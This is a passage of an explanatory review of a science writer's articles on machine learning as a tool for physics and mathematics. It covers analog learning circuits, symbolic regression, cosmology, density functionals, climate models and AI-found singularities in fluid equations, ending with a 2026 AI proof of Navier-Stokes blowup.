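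Self-training circuits have become nonlinear, with transistors replacing the resistors. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) describes one with 32 adjustable connections, twice as many as the flower circuit had. According to Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, that is still the most in any such circuit built. They also simulated much larger circuits. One with 1,247 transistors classified small images of digits with 98.06 percent accuracy, about two points better than a linear classifier. Another, with 13,664 transistors and a vocabulary of 122 words and symbols, generated new grammatical sentences about quantum mechanics.

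Companies have had more success with a less radical approach. Lightmatter and Lightelligence make processors that use light for the multiplications in an ordinary neural network and electronics to add up the results. The processors reach nearly digital precision, according to *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*. They keep the standard mathematics, whereas McMahon's idea was to use whatever mixing a physical system does naturally.

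The gap between a physical device and its digital model is still a problem. Oguz, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents*, started with an optical network that distinguished the digits 0, 1 and 2 with 98 percent accuracy in simulation but 35 percent on the actual equipment. The usual remedy, a model carefully fitted to the device, raised accuracy to 96.3 percent and took about 67,000 camera images. The researchers instead gave the job to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs its own programs. It displayed test patterns, studied the camera images and redesigned the optics, and with notes from an earlier session it reached 96.8 percent. GPT-3, Wood's example of inefficient digital learning, is the same kind of program as the one that trained this physical network.

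## Machine learning as a tool for physics and mathematics

Three weeks before his article on plates and circuits, Wood wrote about symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for a short, readable equation that fits a set of data. The article, *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*, appeared in Quanta Magazine on May 10, 2022. Spreadsheet programs do a limited version of this when they fit a line to some points, but the user picks the type of curve and the program only fills in the numbers. Symbolic regression also has to find the type of curve.

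### Rediscovering Kepler's third law

The cognitive scientist Patrick Langley developed one of the first such programs, BACON, in the late 1970s. Given planets' orbital periods and distances from the sun, it multiplied and divided the two in different ways until some combination gave the same number for every planet. Wood describes this method without working through it, but three planets are enough to try it. Here P is the period in years and D is the distance, with the Earth-sun distance as 1.

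| Planet | P | D | P/D | P²/D² | P²/D³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.881 | 1.524 | 1.234 | 1.523 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 11.86 | 5.203 | 2.279 | 5.196 | 0.999 |

P/D grows with distance, so it isn't the answer. Its square almost equals the distance, so dividing that square by the distance gives about 1 for all three planets. The square of the period is therefore proportional to the cube of the distance, which is Kepler's third law. The search is easy here because somebody had already chosen the right two columns, period and distance.

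### The equation for cell division

A dozen columns of data allow far too many combinations to try in order. In 2009 Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt, roboticists at Cornell, released Eureqa, which made random changes to equations and kept the ones that fitted best. It was powerful, but a small change in the data could produce a completely different formula. Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo, who had used Eureqa in their own research on networks, built a replacement they called the Bayesian machine scientist.

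Their program scores an equation by how much it compresses the data. Wood explains that if 1,000 dots lie on a straight line, two numbers can replace them, the line's slope and its height. (Strictly, the line replaces only the dots' vertical positions, and you would still need the horizontal ones.) Guimerà told him "There is no arbitrariness here", which is nearly right, but the program also needs a starting view of which equations are likely. The researchers took that view from the equations in Wikipedia, a choice that matters less when there is plenty of data.

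Wood opens the article with the program's first success. In 2017 the biophysicist Xavier Trepat wanted to know what makes a cell divide, and his group had measured more than a dozen properties of cells. Within minutes the program produced an equation based on a cell's size multiplied by how hard its neighbors squeeze it. The equation predicted the time of division ten times more accurately than size or any other single property did.

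The researchers had not yet published the program, and Guimerà thought no reviewer would trust its result. So they tested hundreds of pairs of variables by hand, in a way they knew would lead to the same answer, and reported that analysis in 2018. Wood tells this story frankly, but he quotes nobody on whether the researchers should have said how they first got the result.

He uses the example to contrast symbolic regression with neural networks, writing that the equation could help people understand why cells divide, whereas a neural network could only predict when. That goes a little too far, because an equation that fits the data doesn't show that squeezing causes division. But biologists can see from the equation which two quantities to look at next, which they couldn't see from a neural network's millions of weights.

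Laure Zanna, a climate physicist at New York University, told Wood that she had used neural networks to add the effect of small whirlpools to coarse ocean models. The networks worked well, but she found it hard to be happy with thousands of parameters. She then tried a related method, sparse regression, which starts with a library of perhaps a thousand terms and repeatedly deletes the least useful. This produced a short equation about how water stretches, shears and rotates.

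Researchers have also combined the two approaches. Miles Cranmer, then a graduate student at Princeton, and his colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of positions of planets and moons, then searched for an equation that matched what part of the network was doing. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation, along with the masses of the planets and moons.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also found that their program always recovered the equation that had produced the data when the data were clean enough, but never did above a certain level of noise, because many equations fitted equally well. Wood concludes that no other scientist, human or machine, could succeed where the program fails. This holds for a scientist who has only the same data, but one who can take better measurements or knows something else about the system may still find the equation.

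Quanta has corrected the article twice, both times over credit and without affecting Wood's explanation of the science. The first correction, on the day of publication, added two missing co-authors of the sparse regression method. The second, nine days later, credited several computer scientists, not just John Koza, with developing the use of genetic algorithms (the random changes in Eureqa) to find equations.

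### Galaxies, electrons and extra dimensions

The first of the 2022 articles, Quanta Magazine's *Any Single Galaxy Reveals the Composition of an Entire Universe*, is about a neural network that surprised the people who built it. Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro, an astrophysicist at the Flatiron Institute in New York, had given an undergraduate, Jupiter Ding, a practice exercise, for which Ding trained a network on nearly a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. The proportion of matter in these universes ranged from 10 to 50 percent. The network could estimate that proportion to within 10 percent of its true value from about 17 properties of one galaxy. If the true figure was 30 percent, the estimate would be roughly 27 to 33.

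The team spent half a year finding out how. They hid some of the properties, retrained the network and checked how much worse it did. A property related to the galaxy's rotation speed was among the most important, which makes sense because galaxies should be heavier and spin faster in a universe with more dark matter.

But the simulations came in two versions, with different rules for how galaxies form, and a network trained on one version did badly on the other. Wood writes that the network would certainly fail on the Milky Way. The headline is much too strong, because the result applies only to simulated galaxies and to one feature of their universes. Quanta disclosed in an editor's note that a co-author was president of the Simons Foundation, which funds the magazine.

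Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Complexity Tamed by Machine Learning* (2022) is about a problem in chemistry. The exact quantum description of a molecule's electrons quickly becomes too large for any computer to store as electrons are added. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of the electrons, meaning how thickly they are spread at each point, contains the same information. Some rule must give the molecule's energy from that density, but nobody knows the exact rule, so scientists use approximations.

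John Perdew of Temple University built SCAN, the best-known recent approximation of the density functional, to obey all 17 mathematical conditions that physicists knew an approximation of its kind should satisfy. A neural network designed on similar principles beat SCAN by only about 10 percent, which suggests that Perdew had already done nearly as well as that kind of approximation allows.

The AI company DeepMind relied more on data. Its researchers trained a network on molecules with known energies, including hundreds whose energies they had calculated on supercomputers. Earlier rules had mixed two ways of calculating part of the energy, often in a fixed ratio of 80 to 20. The network learned to vary the ratio from point to point around the molecule. The resulting rule, DM21, was better than SCAN for a wide range of molecules.

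DM21's training examples came from the first three rows of the periodic table, so Wood warns that it may not work for metals or solids. Perdew made a complaint similar to Zanna's, telling Wood that he probably wouldn't spend much time on machine learning, because machines "can't yet explain to us what they have learned".

In April 2024 Wood returned to machine learning with *AI Starts to Sift Through String Theory’s Near-Endless Possibilities*, published in Quanta Magazine. String theory requires six extra dimensions of space, curled up too small to notice, and their shape determines which particles exist and how heavy they are. To calculate a mass, physicists need the shape's metric, a function that gives the distance between any two points on it. Mathematicians had proved that these metrics exist, but nobody had managed to write one down.

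A neural network can approximate a metric that satisfies Einstein's equations in empty space. The network starts with a guess, and the computer checks it at thousands of points for a kind of curvature that should be zero under those equations. Training then adjusts the network until that curvature almost disappears. This needs no examples of correct metrics, because the equations are enough to test each guess.

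A group led by Burt Ovrut and Andre Lukas combined such a network with 11 others and calculated the masses of three types of quark for six shapes of the extra dimensions. None of the six can describe our universe, because two of the quarks came out with identical masses. By one count there are 10⁵⁰⁰ plausible arrangements of the extra dimensions, so physicists can't check them all.

Wood quotes several people who doubt the value of the search. Renate Loll of Radboud University wasn't sure what physicists would learn even from a match, and wanted to see predictions of something new. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study called string theory's record of correct statements about the universe "really garbage".

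### Clouds

*Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (Quanta Magazine, February 2026) brings Wood's total on machine learning to seven articles. Wood explains that a change of 2 or 3 percent in cloud cover can alter a forecast of global warming by several degrees. But clouds can be just meters across, and even a flagship model on the world's most powerful supercomputer divided the planet into pieces about three kilometers wide. Climate scientists therefore add terms to their equations to imitate the effect of clouds, and adjust those terms partly by judgment.

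Tapio Schneider of the California Institute of Technology keeps the equations and uses machine learning to choose the numbers in them. His group trained an algorithm on more than 8,000 detailed cloud simulations that researchers at Google had produced. Chris Bretherton of the Allen Institute for AI largely gives up the equations. His group's neural network, ACE2, learned from 50 years of atmospheric data to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. In a British test covering 23 years, it forecast temperature and rainfall a season ahead nearly as well as the best conventional model, and it took two minutes on one machine.

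Nobody has shown that this works for a century, which would take about 146,000 of those steps. Wood notes that small errors can build up along the way and that a warmer planet will have weather unlike anything in the training data.

### Blowups in the equations of fluids

Accumulating errors are also the main obstacle in Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations*, from January 9, 2026. The article is about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, including the air in conventional climate models. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations always give sensible answers or whether some quantity, such as the speed of a vortex, can become infinite, which is called a singularity or blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof either way.

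A much simpler equation shows what a blowup is. Suppose a quantity u grows at a rate equal to its own square, and starts at 1. The solution is

u = 1 / (1 − t)

where t is time. At t = 0.9 the quantity is 10, at t = 0.99 it is 100, and at t = 1 it is infinite. If it starts at 1.01 instead, it blows up at about t = 0.99. The singularity is stable, because a small change at the start shifts it slightly but doesn't prevent it.

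Any change to the initial conditions, however small, prevents an unstable singularity from forming. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, compares finding one to balancing a pen on its tip. Many mathematicians expected any singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations to be unstable.

Computer simulations miss unstable singularities because they calculate a fluid's motion one moment at a time and round off the numbers at each step. If a rounding error of one part in 10 quadrillion doubles at every step, after about 53 steps it is as large as the quantity itself, and the simulated fluid has moved away from the singularity.

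Simulations can find stable singularities. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder, with the top and bottom halves spinning in opposite directions. They used the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. The spin at certain points on the wall grew until the computer could no longer calculate it. Hou and Jiajie Chen proved in 2022 that this was a real singularity.

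Buckmaster and Ching-Yao Lai, now at Stanford, used a physics-informed neural network, or PINN, which learns to satisfy an equation instead of matching a collection of data. They looked for singularities that keep the same shape as they grow, so that zooming in at the right rate makes them appear to stand still. The simple equation shows why this helps. Write the solution as u = A / (1 − t), where A is an unknown number. The growth rate of u is then A / (1 − t)², and its square is A² / (1 − t)². Setting the two equal and canceling the (1 − t)² leaves

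A = A²

The problem no longer involves time. A guess of A = 0.9 misses by 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, and a guess of 0.99 misses by about 0.01. This gap is called the residual, and training a PINN means adjusting its weights to shrink it. For a fluid, A is a function with a value at every point in space, and the network also has to find the right zoom rate. Since the computer never moves the fluid forward in time, errors can't grow from one time step to the next. "There's no time, so you don't care that it's unstable," Buckmaster told Wood.

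The equation is also solved by A = 0, but that solution describes a quantity that never changes, so a search needs guidance. Wood reports that the researchers set up their networks to favor features they expected a singularity to have.

In September 2025, a team of more than 20, including researchers at Google DeepMind, announced nine new candidates, eight of them unstable. Four were in Hou and Luo's can, four in equations for water seeping through soil or rock, and one in a one-dimensional model with something like viscosity. Wood says that nobody had yet proved any of them. He quotes Charlie Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official statement of the prize problem, on the "graveyards" of supposed singularities in the Euler equations. The case for these candidates was their precision, which was about a billion times better than that of the group's first attempts.

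Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* covers the same research more briefly and says that Buckmaster's group had earlier obtained the first stable singularity in the Euler equations. Wood's account is more accurate on this point, because the network had only rediscovered Hou and Luo's candidate. His article needed a clarification four days after publication to recognize Lai's part in developing the method.

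### Wood on the podcast

Wood discussed the article with Samir Patel, Quanta's editor in chief, in The Quanta Podcast's *Mathematicians Want To Make Fluid Equations Glitch Out* (2026), released on February 10. Quanta Magazine's *The Quanta Podcast* lists the episode under the article's title. The transcript is machine-generated and misspells Thomas Hou as "Thomas Ho", so some of its wording may be slightly off.

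Wood says that the story drew him in as a physics reporter because it has "some physics energy to it", although it is really pure mathematics. This is his clearest explanation for choosing a story that involves AI, and it has nothing to do with AI. He also explains why mathematicians expected an unstable blowup. Viscosity spreads out energy before it can build up, but an unstable singularity may form too fast for viscosity to stop it. He adds that some mathematicians might disagree with this picture.

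Wood and Patel treat AI purely as a way to find solutions. Wood doesn't appear to have made any public statement about AI safety, risk or governance.

Wood thought it plausible that someone would find a singularity in the Euler equations without a boundary, such as the wall of the can, within a few years. He considered the Navier-Stokes problem much harder, and said "who knows when that would happen?"

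### The Navier-Stokes proof

It happened seven months later, on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up in three dimensions. A group of 10,000 AI agents had found the proof using an unreleased model. It has passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Konstantin Kakaes, a contributing writer, reported the news in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), which isn't on Wood's list of articles.

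Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, his newsletter for Quanta on AI and mathematics, that Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, found a proof of a singularity in the three-dimensional Euler equations in August and announced it in the same week as OpenAI's announcement. This was presumably the version without a boundary, since Hou and Chen had already solved the case of a fluid in a can.

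Wood's caution in February was reasonable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, a leader of the PINN research, had told him that mathematicians didn't have good enough ideas for Navier-Stokes. *From the Lab* (2026), Brown's profile of Gómez-Serrano, appeared 13 days before OpenAI's announcement and suggests that proving any Navier-Stokes candidate could take years.

A dispute over credit followed. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians had been trading rumors about the proof's origins, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Brumfiel's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were also saying they weren't learning much from the proof. Perdew had raised much the same objection when speaking to Wood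 in 2022 about a network that predicted the energies of molecules.
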